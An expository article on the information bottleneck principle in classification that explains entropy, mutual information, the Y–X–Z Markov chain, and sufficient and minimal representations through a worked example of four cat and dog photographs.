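# The information bottleneck principle: minimal sufficient representations for predicting a class label

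## Entropy, mutual information and the classification setting

The information bottleneck principle is a proposal about what makes a good internal description of data. It comes from information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Researchers have applied the principle to classification, where a system receives an input such as a photograph and has to name what it shows. In that setting, the principle describes which information in the image a classifier must keep to name the object and which it can drop.

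A representation can drop most of the information in an image and still be enough to classify it. Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, point out that an image may take about 1 MB to store, whereas a detailed caption takes about 1 kB and is typically enough to classify the image. They built an image compressor that keeps only what is needed for the many tasks whose answer stays the same when the image is cropped or its brightness changes. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, its files were more than 1,000 times smaller than JPEG files, and classification from them was no worse. For a single task, storing only the predicted label takes the fewest bits. This measure doesn't include the computation needed to predict the label.

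### Inputs, labels and representations

Measuring this requires three random variables. X is the input, such as a photograph from the population the classifier will face. Y is the label, the name of the object in the photograph. The problem fixes their joint distribution p(x,y), so the designer of the classifier cannot change it. Z is the representation, a variable that the system computes from X and then uses in place of X. An example is the activity of a hidden layer (a layer of a neural network between its input and its output). Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, treat a whole layer as one random variable and ignore what individual neurons do.

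The encoder is the rule that turns inputs into representations. It is written p(z|x), the probability of getting representation z when the input is x. In an ordinary trained network, the encoder is deterministic, so for each x a single z has probability 1. An encoder can also be random. For example, if the network adds a little noise to a layer's activity, the same photograph gives a slightly different z each time. The notation p(z|x) covers both cases.

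An example with four inputs illustrates all the quantities. Let X be a, b, c or d, each with probability 1/4, and let Y be 1 or 0. The probability that Y = 1 is 0.9 when X is a or b, and 0.1 when X is c or d. For instance, a and b could be photographs of a cat by day and by night, c and d the same for a dog, and Y a label that annotators get wrong one time in ten.

| Input x | Picture | p(x) | Probability of Y = 1 given x | p(x, Y = 1) | p(x, Y = 0) |
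|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | cat by day | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| b | cat by night | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| c | dog by day | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| d | dog by night | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.225 |

### Measuring uncertainty and information

Shannon's measures start from the surprise of a single event. Scarlett (2025), in the lecture notes *CS5275 Lecture 8*, lists the properties a measure of surprise should have. It should be non-negative, be zero for a certain event, never decrease as the event becomes rarer, vary smoothly with the probability, and add up over independent events. Only log(1/p) has all of these properties, up to the choice of base. Base 2 gives bits and base e gives nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats. An event of probability 1/2 carries 1 bit, and an event of probability 1/10 carries 3.32 bits.

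Entropy is the average surprise:

H(X) = Σₓ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

It is the uncertainty about X before one looks, which is the same number as the information one gains on average by looking. (Values with probability zero contribute nothing to the sum.) It also has a practical meaning: the best strategy for finding out X with yes–no questions needs, on average, between H(X) and H(X) + 1 of them. For the four inputs each term is 1/4 × log₂ 4 = 0.5, so

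H(X) = 4 × 0.5 = 2 bits,

and two questions do settle it, for instance "is it the cat?" and "is it by day?". For the label, the probability that Y = 1 is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.5, so

H(Y) = 0.5 × log₂ 2 + 0.5 × log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

Both variables have the maximum possible entropy. A variable with k possible values has at most log₂ k bits of entropy and reaches that limit only when the values are equally likely.

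Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about one variable that remains, on average, after one has seen another:

H(Y|X) = Σₓ p(x) H(Y|X = x)

Here H(Y|X = x) is simply the entropy of the label for one particular input. For a it is

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

Input b gives the same sum, and so do c and d with the two probabilities swapped, so the average is H(Y|X) = 0.469 bits. This uncertainty comes from the annotators' inconsistency, and no classifier can remove it by extracting more information from the photograph.

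Observing X never raises the uncertainty about Y on average, but a particular observation can. In Scarlett's example, a variable equals 0 in 99 cases out of 100, so its entropy is 0.08 bits. An unusual observation may make both values equally likely, which raises the uncertainty to 1 bit.

Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before and the uncertainty after:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

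It is the number of bits by which seeing the input reduces, on average, the uncertainty about the label. In the example,

I(X;Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

Mutual information is also called information gain, a name the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) also gives. When X is an input and Y its label, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, call I(X;Y) the relevant information and stress that the choice of Y determines which features of X are relevant. If Y recorded the time of day instead of the animal, different features of the same four photographs would be relevant.

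Mutual information is symmetric, so I(X;Y) also equals H(X) − H(X|Y). In the example, given the label 1, the four inputs have probabilities 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05, with entropy 2 × 0.45 × log₂(1/0.45) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) = 1.037 + 0.432 = 1.469 bits. The entropy is the same given the label 0, so H(X|Y) = 1.469 bits and I(X;Y) = 2 − 1.469 = 0.531 bits, which matches H(Y) − H(Y|X).

Mutual information is zero when the two variables are independent, and it can never exceed the entropy of either one. The second limit largely explains why a classifier can discard so much of its input. *Pareto-optimal data compression for binary classification tasks* (2019) gives the example of equal numbers of cat and dog pictures. The label has 1 bit of entropy, so a picture holds at most 1 bit about it, whatever its resolution. With a thousand equally likely classes, the limit is about 10 bits. A 1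 MB file can hold 8 million bits, and even the 1 kB caption can hold 8,000. Most of the information in the pixels has little to do with the label, and Tishby and Zaslavsky make the same point about classification inputs in general.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same values:

D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x))

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) is the average number of extra bits per symbol needed to compress data that follow P with a code built for Q. It is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. (Since ln α ≤ α − 1 for every positive α, with equality only at α = 1, −D(P‖Q) in nats is at most Σ P(Q/P − 1), which is at most 1 − 1 = 0.) The order of the two distributions matters, so the divergence is not strictly a distance, though people often call it one. If P is the label probabilities for a, (0.9, 0.1), and Q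 is an even split, (0.5, 0.5), then D(P‖Q) is 0.531 bits and D(Q‖P) is 0.737 bits.

That 0.531 is no coincidence. Mutual information is itself a divergence, between the joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

I(X;Y) = D(p(x,y)‖p(x)p(y)) = Σₓ p(x) D(p(y|x)‖p(y))

In the last form, each input contributes according to how far its label probabilities lie from the overall ones. Here the two labels are equally likely overall, and all four inputs have the same divergence from that even split, 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits.

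### Information with a representation in hand

Once there is a representation Z, one also wants to know what the original input would still add for somebody who already has Z. Conditional mutual information measures this:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

It is the reduction in uncertainty about Y that X brings on top of Z, on average over the values of Z.

Suppose an encoder passes b and d through unchanged but outputs the same symbol, "day", for both a and c. It outputs "day" half the time, and the two labels are then equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. When it outputs b or d, the uncertainty is 0.469 bits, as before. So H(Y|Z) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.469 = 0.7345 bits, and I(Z;Y) = 1 − 0.7345 = 0.2655 bits. Seeing the photograph as well as Z reduces the uncertainty to 0.469 bits, so I(X;Y|Z) = 0.7345 − 0.469 = 0.2655 bits. The encoder has therefore lost half of the 0.531 bits of relevant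 information.

This encoder keeps I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X) bits of information about the photograph as a whole. It is deterministic, so H(Z|X) = 0 and I(X;Z) equals the entropy of Z, 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. With a random encoder, I(X;Z) is less than H(Z). An encoder that ignored the photograph and tossed a fair coin would produce a Z with 1 bit of entropy and no information about X. I(X;Z) is therefore a better measure than H(Z) of how much of the input a representation retains.

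Conditioning on a third variable can increase mutual information. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Information measures* gives the standard example. A and B are independent fair coin tosses, and C records whether they differ. A and C are independent, so I(A;C) = 0, but once B is known, A determines C, so I(A;C|B) = 1 bit. However, I(X;Y|Z) never exceeds I(X;Y) when the encoder computes Z from X alone.

### Two facts about mutual information

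The mutual information between X and Y stays the same if every value of X is given a new name, with different names for different values, because the formulas contain only probabilities. The same is true of renaming the values of Y. For example, if the pixels of every photograph are shuffled in the same fixed order, a person can no longer see a cat, but I(X;Y) is unchanged because anyone who knows the order can undo the shuffle.

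This property makes mutual information a convenient measure for neural networks, where two layers may hold the same information in quite different neurons. As Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby acknowledge, it also means that when the label is a fixed function of the input, mutual information alone cannot distinguish a simple rule from one that is practically random. Storing the label counted as a fair answer earlier because mutual information does not measure how hard the label was to find.

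Processing cannot add information. This is the data processing inequality: if an encoder computes Z from X alone, with or without added noise, then

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

The proof needs only the definitions above.

1. By definition, I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z).
2. Seeing X as well as Z cannot raise the average uncertainty about Y, so this is at most H(Y) − H(Y|X,Z).
3. Z came from X alone, so it adds nothing for somebody who has X, and H(Y|X,Z) = H(Y|X).
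4. What remains is H(Y) − H(Y|X), which is I(X;Y).

The two sides differ by exactly I(X;Y|Z), the 0.2655 bits that the clumsy encoder lost. Nothing computed from its output can recover them. Tishby and Zaslavsky note that, in a network, later layers likewise cannot recover information about the label that an earlier layer has lost.

The inequality means that the later layers of a good classifier hold at most as much information about the label as the pixels do. They can seem to hold more because their information is in a form that a simple final step can use, but by the relabelling property, mutual information does not depend on that form.

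According to the information bottleneck principle, a good representation Z is sufficient, meaning it keeps all the information that X carries about Y, and minimal, meaning it keeps as little information about X as a sufficient representation can. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) proposed the idea in *The information bottleneck method* as a general way to compress data. Tishby later applied it to neural networks, with Noga Zaslavsky in 2015 and with Ravid Schwartz-Ziv in 2017.

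## The chain Y–X–Z: a representation sees the label only through the input

A classifier at work has a photograph and no label, since finding the label is its job. Whatever it computes along the way can depend on the label only as far as the photograph does. In symbols, this is a condition on the encoder:

p(z|x,y) = p(z|x)

Once the input x is known, also knowing the label does not change the probability of any representation z. This condition is usually written as Y–X–Z, a Markov chain, in which each variable depends on earlier ones only through the one immediately before it. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016), which adapted the 1999 method to neural networks, says the condition means that Z cannot depend "directly" on the label.

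Z and Y are usually far from independent. In the four-photograph example, a Z that names the animal matches the label nine times in ten. The chain rules out only information about the label that does not come from the photograph. If an annotator mislabels one cat in ten at random, no encoder can identify the mislabeled cat from its photograph. A random encoder also satisfies the condition, as long as its noise is unrelated to the label. *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck* (Federici, Dutta and colleagues, 2020) includes this condition in its definition of a representation.

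The condition has several equivalent forms. By Bayes' rule,

p(y|x,z) = p(y|x) p(z|x,y) / p(z|x) = p(y|x),

so somebody who already has the photograph learns nothing more about the label from Z. It follows that p(y,z|x) = p(y|x) p(z|x), and that I(Y;Z|X) = 0. These forms treat Y and Z alike, and none of them settles what causes what. The chain holds if an annotator looks at a photograph and writes down a label, and it holds equally if a cat (the label) stands in front of the camera and produces the photograph.

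### What follows once the encoder is in place

Under the chain, the distribution of all three variables is a product of two factors:

p(x,y,z) = p(x,y) p(z|x)

The problem supplies p(x,y) and the designer supplies the encoder. Summing out one variable at a time gives the joint distribution of each pair:

- X and Y: p(x,y), as before
- X and Z: p(x,z) = p(x) p(z|x)
- Y and Z: p(y,z) = Σₓ p(x,y) p(z|x)

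Take an encoder that names the animal but gets it wrong one time in five. The probability that it outputs "cat" is 0.8 for a and b and 0.2 for c and d. Then

p(Y = 1, Z = cat) = 2 × 0.225 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.025 × 0.2 = 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.37.

It outputs "cat" half the time, so the label is 1 in 0.37/0.5 = 74% of those cases. This calculation requires no further assumption about how labels relate to representations.

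### Two ways to split the information

The chain also yields two identities. The information that the input and the label together give about Z is H(Z) − H(Z|X,Y), which can be split in two ways.

1. Adding and subtracting H(Z|X) gives I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z|X).
2. Adding and subtracting H(Z|Y) gives I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).
3. The two sums are equal, and the chain makes I(Y;Z|X) zero.

So

I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

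The other identity is the data processing inequality with its gap written in:

I(X;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z).

Both identities contain I(Z;Y), what the representation says about the label. What remains of I(X;Z) is I(X;Z|Y), which Federici and colleagues call superfluous information: what Z keeps about the photograph beyond what it says about the label. What remains of I(X;Y) is I(X;Y|Z), the relevant information that the encoder has lost. Here are five encoders for the four photographs, with all quantities in bits:

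| Encoder | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Superfluous information | Lost relevant information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the photograph on unchanged | 2 | 0.531 | 1.469 | 0 |
| Merges a and c into "day" | 1.5 | 0.266 | 1.234 | 0.266 |
| Names the animal | 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0 |
| Names the time of day | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.531 |
| Names the animal, wrong one time in five | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.105 | 0.358 |

In each row, I(Z;Y) and the superfluous information add up to I(X;Z), and I(Z;Y) and the lost information add up to 0.531. The encoder that names the animal and the one that names the time of day each keep 1 bit about the photograph, but only the animal helps predict the label. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*, use a similar pair, built from two independent fair coin tosses, to prove that a penalty on I(X;Z) alone does not distinguish useful bits from useless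 ones. They therefore propose a training method that adds a separate penalty on what Z keeps about the input within each class or group of classes.

"Superfluous" is a slightly unfair name for the 0.469 bits in the animal row, which are there because the annotators make mistakes. Somebody who knows only the label is still unsure of the animal, and Z removes that uncertainty. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) point out in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* that I(X;Z|Y), unlike I(X;Z), can fall to zero while Z keeps its information about the label. That is true when each input has only one possible label. In the example, any photograph can receive either label, so the chain means I(X;Z|Y) cannot be zero for a useful Z. If it were zero, Z would have the same distribution for every photograph that can carry the label 1. All four can, so Z would contain no information about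 the photograph or its label.

### The bounds, and what happens without the chain

Superfluous information is never negative, so besides the data processing inequality, I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y), the chain gives

I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z).

A representation cannot hold more information about the label than it holds about the photograph.

An encoder that copies the label, Z = Y, violates both inequalities, because I(Z;Y) = 1 bit while I(X;Y) and I(X;Z) are each only 0.531 bits. The excess of 0.469 bits is I(Y;Z|X), which the chain sets to zero. Wieczorek and Roth (2019) explain in *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* that the method needs a condition on Z because copying the label would otherwise be a solution, though a useless one.

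For inputs with a finite number of values, Federici and colleagues add an upper limit on I(X;Z). Superfluous information cannot exceed H(X|Y), the uncertainty about the input that remains once the label is known, so I(X;Z) ≤ I(Z;Y) + H(X|Y). Together with the earlier limits and I(Z;Y) ≥ 0, this confines every representation to a parallelogram in the information plane, the plot of I(Z;Y) against I(X;Z). In the example, its corners are (0, 0), (0.531, 0.531), (2, 0.531) and (1.469, 0). No encoder reaches the corner (0.531, 0.531), because it would have to keep all of the input's information about the label and nothing superfluous.

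### The other chain, X–Z–Y

The chain Y–X–Z describes how the bottleneck method constructs Z. The designer computes Z from X alone, whatever dependence X and Y have in the data. Tishby and colleagues noted in a 1999 footnote that the chain is "not a modeling assumption", because Z is not a hidden variable in a model of the data. A hidden-variable model would suppose that an unseen factor Z produced both the input and the label, which can be tested against the data. Data cannot refute the chain, but a designer can break it by giving the encoder the label.

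A hidden-variable model would need the chain X–Z–Y, which means p(y|x,z) = p(y|z). Once Z is known, the photograph then gives no further information about the label, so Z accounts for all the dependence between X and Y. The encoder that merges a and c doesn't satisfy this condition. Given "day", the label is 1 half the time, but it is 1 nine times in ten for the cat by day and one time in ten for the dog by day. The encoder that names the animal does satisfy it, because the time of day makes no difference to the label.

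The chain X–Z–Y means that I(X;Y|Z) = 0. By the identity for I(X;Y), a representation Z that satisfies Y–X–Z also satisfies X–Z–Y exactly when I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), that is, when Z is sufficient. Tishby and Zaslavsky accordingly warn that X–Z–Y is incorrect in general.

*TherML* (Alemi and Fischer, 2018) measures how far the actual joint distribution, in which an encoder computes Z from X, is from the desired kind, in which Z is a common factor that makes X and Y independent given Z. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the actual distribution to the nearest distribution of the desired kind. If we leave out the network's weights and the unknown process that generates the data, it reduces to I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y), the information about Y that is lost when X is encoded as Z.

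Wieczorek and Roth see a conflict between the two chains in the neural-network version of the method. Its derivation assumes Y–X–Z, but the network generates its output from Z alone, which they read as X–Z–Y. Requiring both would rule out many joint distributions. They therefore derive the training objective without Y–X–Z, and argue that the method needs only that no arrow run directly from Y to Z. But much of the conflict comes from using Y for both the network's prediction and the label that came with the photograph. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, give the prediction its own symbol, Ŷ, and write the chain Y–X–Z–Ŷ. This chain holds for any encoder, whether or not Z is sufficient.

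### From one representation to many layers

In a plain feedforward network, each layer computes its activity from the layer before and from nothing else. For two hidden layers the chain is

Y–X–Z₁–Z₂–Ŷ.

The inequalities apply at every link:

I(X;Y) ≥ I(Z₁;Y) ≥ I(Z₂;Y) ≥ I(Ŷ;Y)

I(X;Z₁) ≥ I(X;Z₂) ≥ I(X;Ŷ)

Suppose Z₁ names the animal and Z₂ is a noisy copy of Z₁ that is wrong one time in five. Information about the photograph falls from 2 bits in the photograph itself to 1 bit in Z₁ and 0.278 bits in Z₂. Information about the label is 0.531 bits in both the photograph and Z₁, then falls to 0.173 bits in Z₂. The inequalities guarantee only that neither quantity increases along the chain, so the values for the layers of real trained networks have to be measured.

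The ordering reverses for information about the network's output Ŷ rather than the true label Y. *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets* (2021) notes that I(X;Ŷ) ≤ I(Z₁;Ŷ) ≤ I(Z₂;Ŷ), which follows from reading the chain backward from the output. Layers nearer the output hold at least as much information about the network's answer as earlier layers do, but no more about the true label.

Any group of neurons Z satisfies Y–X–Z, even if it isn't a whole layer, because the network computes every neuron from x. The longer chain Y–X–Z–Ŷ holds only if every path from the input to the prediction passes through the group.

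For that reason, skip connections, which carry activity past one or more layers, can break the ordering. Suppose Z₁ encodes only the time of day, but a skip connection also passes the original photograph to Z₂. Then I(Z₁;Y) is 0 and I(Z₂;Y) can be 0.531 bits. The chain Y–X–Z₂ still holds, since Z₂ comes from the photograph alone, but X–Z₁–Z₂ does not. Grouping layers can restore the chain. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, observe that in ResNets, a family of image networks with short skip connections, the layers need not form a chain but the blocks do. U-Nets, which mark out regions in images, have skip connections that run from early layers to late ones, so no small block contains them. In the 2021 analysis, some of the inequalities were expected to fail between U-Net layers, and experiments confirmed that they did. A U-Net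 still gives a chain if Z includes all the activity that later layers have yet to use.

### Weights that have seen the labels

Labels can also affect the representation through training. A training algorithm takes a sample of labeled photographs and returns the weights W, the numbers that determine what the network computes. The encoder is then p(z|x,w), where w depends on the sample's labels.

Trained weights depend on the labels of the training photographs, but the chain holds for a new photograph because the weights add no information about its label beyond what the photograph provides. It is still wise to hold the weights constant when measuring I(X;Z). Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and a neuron is 1 for cats and 0 for dogs after half of all training runs and the reverse after the other half. In any one network, the neuron has 1 bit of information about the photograph. Averaged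 over runs, p(z|x) is 1/2 for both values of z, so I(X;Z) is zero. Alemi and Fischer separate the two effects with the identity I(Z;X,W) = I(X;Z) + I(Z;W|X), where the second term measures how much the representation varies with the weights for the same input. In this example, the second term is 1 bit.

The chain can fail to hold on the training photographs. *Deep Regression Representation Learning with Topology* (2024) describes an extreme case, an encoder that outputs the correct label for every training example and one constant for everything else. Suppose it has memorised a thousand distinct cat and dog photographs whose annotators erred one time in ten. If we redraw the labels and retrain the encoder many times, Z always equals the label of the training photograph, errors included. The photograph alone leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the label, and Z removes it, so I(Y;Z|X) is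 0.469 bits. Z therefore gives 1 bit of information about the label, while photographs in general give only 0.531 bits. On new photographs Z is constant and gives no information about the label.

Conditioning on the weights restores the chain, p(z|x,y,w) = p(z|x,w), because a network with given weights computes z from x alone. Kolchinsky and colleagues do this, taking X and Y from the training sample and passing its inputs through a network with given parameters. I(X;Y) is then a property of the sample. Each photograph occurs once in the sample, with one label, so the photograph determines the label and I(X;Y) is about 1 bit. The memorising encoder satisfies every inequality, because it keeps all the information about the label and nothing else, but it is useless on new photographs.

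For this reason Kawaguchi and colleagues compute both I(X;Z|Y) over the whole population of inputs, with the training sample held constant, and the information between the encoder and the training sample, over random draws of that sample. The memorising encoder has almost no superfluous information on the population, so only the second quantity reveals the memorisation. Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019), in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, had already shown that a guarantee based on compression alone fails once the encoder learns from the same sample.

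## The two defining properties: sufficiency and minimality

Many useless encoders satisfy the chain Y–X–Z. The information bottleneck principle selects encoders by sufficiency and minimality, two ideas much older than neural networks.

### From a coin's bias to a photograph's label

Ronald Fisher introduced sufficiency around 1920 for estimating an unknown parameter from data. Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability θ, and three tosses give two heads. The orders heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads each have probability θ²(1 − θ). Given two heads, each order therefore has probability 1/3, whatever θ is. The order adds no information about θ, so the number of heads is a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information in the data about the parameter.

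Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei (2019), in *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning*, state the definition in a form that covers labels as well. A summary Z of X is sufficient for Y if, for all values,

p(x|y,z) = p(x|z)

In Fisher's problem, Y is the parameter and X is the whole list of observations. For a classifier, Y is the label and X is one photograph. In the four-photograph example, let Z be the animal. Photographs a and b are equally common among cat photographs with the label 1 (0.225 each) and among those with the label 0 (0.025 each). Once the animal is known, the time of day gives no further information about the label, just as the order of the tosses gives no further information about the parameter once the number of heads is known.

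Replacing Fisher's parameter with a label changes two things. First, a label has a probability distribution, whereas the parameter is an unknown number, so one must assume a distribution over its values before mutual information makes sense. Second, a statistician can keep tossing the same coin, while a classifier gets only one photograph for each label. This second difference affects whether minimal sufficient representations exist.

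### Three equivalent forms of sufficiency

For any representation that satisfies the chain, random or not, these conditions are equivalent:

1. I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y). The representation holds as much information about the label as the input does.
2. I(X;Y|Z) = 0. Somebody who has Z gains nothing about the label from seeing the input as well.
3. p(y|x) = p(y|z) for every label y, whenever x and z can occur together.

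The identity I(X;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z) makes the two information conditions equivalent. To connect them with the condition on probabilities, Domb (2026), in *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal*, rewrites the lost information as an average divergence:

I(X;Y|Z) = Σ p(x,z) D(p(y|x)‖p(y|z)), summed over x and z

The logarithm inside the divergence splits into a term with p(y|x) and a term with p(y|z). The first averages to −H(Y|X). The second averages to H(Y|Z), because the Markov chain gives p(x,z) p(y|x) = p(x,y,z). Their sum, H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X), equals I(X;Y|Z) because Z gives no information about Y beyond what X gives. Divergences are never negative, so their average is zero only if p(y|x) and p(y|z) agree for every pair (x,z) that can occur.

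This formula also shows how much each photograph contributes to the loss. For the encoder that merges a and c into "day", the whole loss comes from those two photographs and equals 2 × 0.25 × 0.531 = 0.2655 bits.

Under the chain, p(y|z) is the average of p(y|x) over the inputs that lead to z. An average of unequal values differs from at least one of them, so Z is sufficient exactly when the encoder never maps two inputs with different label probabilities to the same z. The encoder that names the wrong animal one time in five fails this test, because it can output "cat" for photographs of both cats and dogs.

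In *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, Armstrong (2026) calls the phrase "sufficient summary" incomplete until one names the task, because the choice of label determines what is relevant.

### Two definitions of minimality

The photograph itself is always sufficient, so sufficiency alone gives no reason to compress it. Of the 15 ways to sort four photographs into groups, only the four that never put a cat with a dog are sufficient. Minimality is a criterion for choosing among these four, and the literature defines it in two ways.

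Achille and Soatto call a sufficient representation Z minimal when no other sufficient representation has a smaller I(X;Z). In the older definition from statistics, a sufficient statistic is minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic, so it can be computed from any of them. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2008), in *Learning and Generalization with the Information Bottleneck*, formally connected the bottleneck method with this older definition.

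If Z* is a function of a sufficient representation Z, the data processing inequality gives I(X;Z*) ≤ I(X;Z). A sufficient representation that is a function of every other sufficient one therefore has the smallest I(X;Z) among them. Proving the converse requires knowing what the minimal representation looks like.

### The posterior map is minimal sufficient

The posterior map sends each input x to its label probabilities p(y|x). Z* denotes its value at the random input X. In the example, Z* is (0.9, 0.1) for the cats and (0.1, 0.9) for the dogs, so it sorts the photographs into ab and cd. Domb gives the full four-step proof that Z* is minimal sufficient.

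1. Z* is sufficient. It gives two inputs the same value only when their label probabilities are equal, and this is the test for sufficiency.
2. Every sufficient Z determines Z*. If z came from x, then p(y|z) = p(y|x). Anyone who has z can compute p(y|z) from the encoder and p(x,y), and the result is the value of Z* for that photograph.
3. Since Z* is a function of Z, the data processing inequality gives I(X;Z) ≥ I(X;Z*).
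4. The input determines Z*, so H(Z*|X) = 0 and I(X;Z*) = H(Z*).

Together these give, for every sufficient Z,

I(X;Z) ≥ H(Z*)

So Z* is minimal by both definitions. The proof goes through for any number of labels and for random encoders.

The result is older than its use in deep learning. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) responded to the bottleneck method within a year, in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*. They had already studied how to group the histories of a process that give the same predictions for its future. When the output depends only on the current input, their rule is to group x and x′ if p(y|x) = p(y|x′). They noted that the philosopher Wesley Salmon had proposed essentially the same grouping in a 1971 book, to explain what causation is.

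With the slash separating groups, several candidates for the four photographs compare as follows:

| Representation | I(X;Z) in bits | I(Z;Y) in bits | Sufficient | Smallest I(X;Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a/b/c/d (the photograph itself) | 2 | 0.531 | yes | no |
| a/b/cd | 1.5 | 0.531 | yes | no |
| ab/cd (the posterior map) | 1 | 0.531 | yes | yes |
| ab/cd plus a fair coin toss | 1 | 0.531 | yes | yes |
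| ac/bd | 1 | 0 | no | – |

The row with the coin toss is where the two definitions part. An exact version of the bound is

I(X;Z) = H(Z*) + I(X;Z|Z*), for every sufficient Z,

so Z attains the minimum exactly when it holds nothing about the photograph beyond Z*. If the encoder is deterministic, Z must then be Z* with its values renamed, and the definitions agree. *Trimming the Independent Fat* (2017) restricts itself to this case and defines the minimal sufficient statistic as the one with the lowest entropy. An encoder that names the animal and also tosses a coin has the smallest possible I(X;Z), yet no other sufficient representation determines the result of the toss. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, state that the two definitions pick out the same set even when encoders may be random. Taken literally, that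 is slightly too strong, though the difference consists only of noise.

### Why the minimum is 1 bit and not 0.531

The minimal sufficient representation keeps 1 bit about the photograph, and no encoder can reduce this to the 0.531 bits of relevant information without losing sufficiency. If Z records the wrong animal one time in ten, I(X;Z) falls to 0.531 bits, but Z then differs from the label 18% of the time and I(Z;Y) falls to 0.320 bits.

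H(Z*), the least information a sufficient representation can carry about the input, can exceed I(X;Y) because specifying the label probabilities can take more information than those probabilities provide about the label. In the example, specifying whether the odds are nine to one for or nine to one against takes one full bit, yet that bit leaves some doubt about the label. The difference between the two quantities is H(Z*|Y), the superfluous information, which is 0.469 bits here and zero when the input fixes the label.

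Armstrong measures the excess information in a representation and shows how to remove it. Given any encoder, the method replaces each photograph with one drawn at random from the photographs that have the same label probabilities, in proportion to how common they are, and encodes the replacement. I(Z;Y) stays the same, and I(X;Z) falls by exactly I(X;Z|Z*). If the original encoder passes the photograph on unchanged, the new one outputs a or b with equal probability for a cat by day. I(X;Z) drops from 2 bits to 1, and the label is as predictable as before. The method also works for encoders that are not sufficient, which matters when trading information about the label for compression. In Armstrong's own example, the input consists of one useful bit and d irrelevant ones. An encoder that copies the irrelevant bits keeps exactly d bits more than necessary, without adding information about the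 label.

Experiments are also complicated by the fact that a sufficient representation may not be minimal. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) concerns the search for brain circuits that represent probabilities. A common test is whether a decoder trained on the recorded activity can recover the correct posterior. But a flexible enough decoder can compute the posterior from activity that merely copies the stimulus, so success shows that the activity is sufficient but does not show whether the circuit has computed anything. The same problem arises when decoding from a layer of an artificial network.

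### Do minimal sufficient representations exist?

The founding papers of the deep-learning version seem to contradict the proof. Tishby and Zaslavsky wrote in 2015 that exact minimal sufficient statistics "may not exist" for general distributions. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby made a stronger claim in 2017, that such statistics "only exist for very special distributions", namely exponential families, which include coin tosses and the normal distribution. Both papers present this as background to the relaxed trade-off, in which Z may lose some information about the label.

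Read as claims about whether minimal sufficient statistics exist, the remarks are wrong for classification. With a finite number of labels, p(y|x) is a finite list of numbers for each input, so the posterior map always exists, and by the proof above it is minimal sufficient. Armstrong's version of the result does not require the set of inputs to be finite either. In Fisher's setting, some families have no minimal sufficient statistic (Bahadur published an example in 1954), but these are pathological, and a finite set of labels rules them out. The 2017 paper contains an exact example of a minimal sufficient representation. Its test problem has 4,096 input patterns, which fall into 64 groups under rotations of a sphere, and the paper describes these groups as a minimal sufficient partition for the kind of rule it studies. Identifying the group takes at most 6 bits, compared with 12 for the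 pattern.

The remarks probably refer to a theorem by Pitman, Koopman and Darmois about the size of a sufficient statistic as the number of observations depending on the same parameter grows. For coin tosses, the number of heads is a sufficient statistic, and it remains a single number however many tosses there are. The theorem is, roughly, that outside exponential families no sufficient statistic of fixed dimension exists, provided the range of possible observations does not depend on the parameter. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is a standard example. Estimating its centre without losing information requires keeping the entire sorted list of observations. That list is a minimal sufficient statistic, so one exists, but it grows with the sample. Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei likewise describe the impossibility of a statistic whose dimension does not depend on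 the number of observations.

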